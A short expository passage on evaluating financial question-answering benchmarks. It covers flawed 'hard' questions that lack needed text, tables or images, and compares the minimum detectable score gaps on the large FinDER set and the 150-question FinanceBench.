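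A large test set can also contain many flawed questions. Lin and colleagues classed 1,437 questions as hard because most models failed on them, but only 372 of these still had all the text, tables and images needed to answer them. The best score was 34.7% on all the hard questions and 54.6% on the complete ones. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore came from missing material, which adding more questions from the same source would not have revealed.

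Some financial question sets include documents and are also large. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) lists FinDER, a freely available set of 5,703 expert-annotated queries that use professional jargon and abbreviations. If two retrieval methods disagreed on 20% of the queries and the queries were independent, the minimum detectable gap would be about 1.7 points, compared with about 10 points on FinanceBench's 150 questions.
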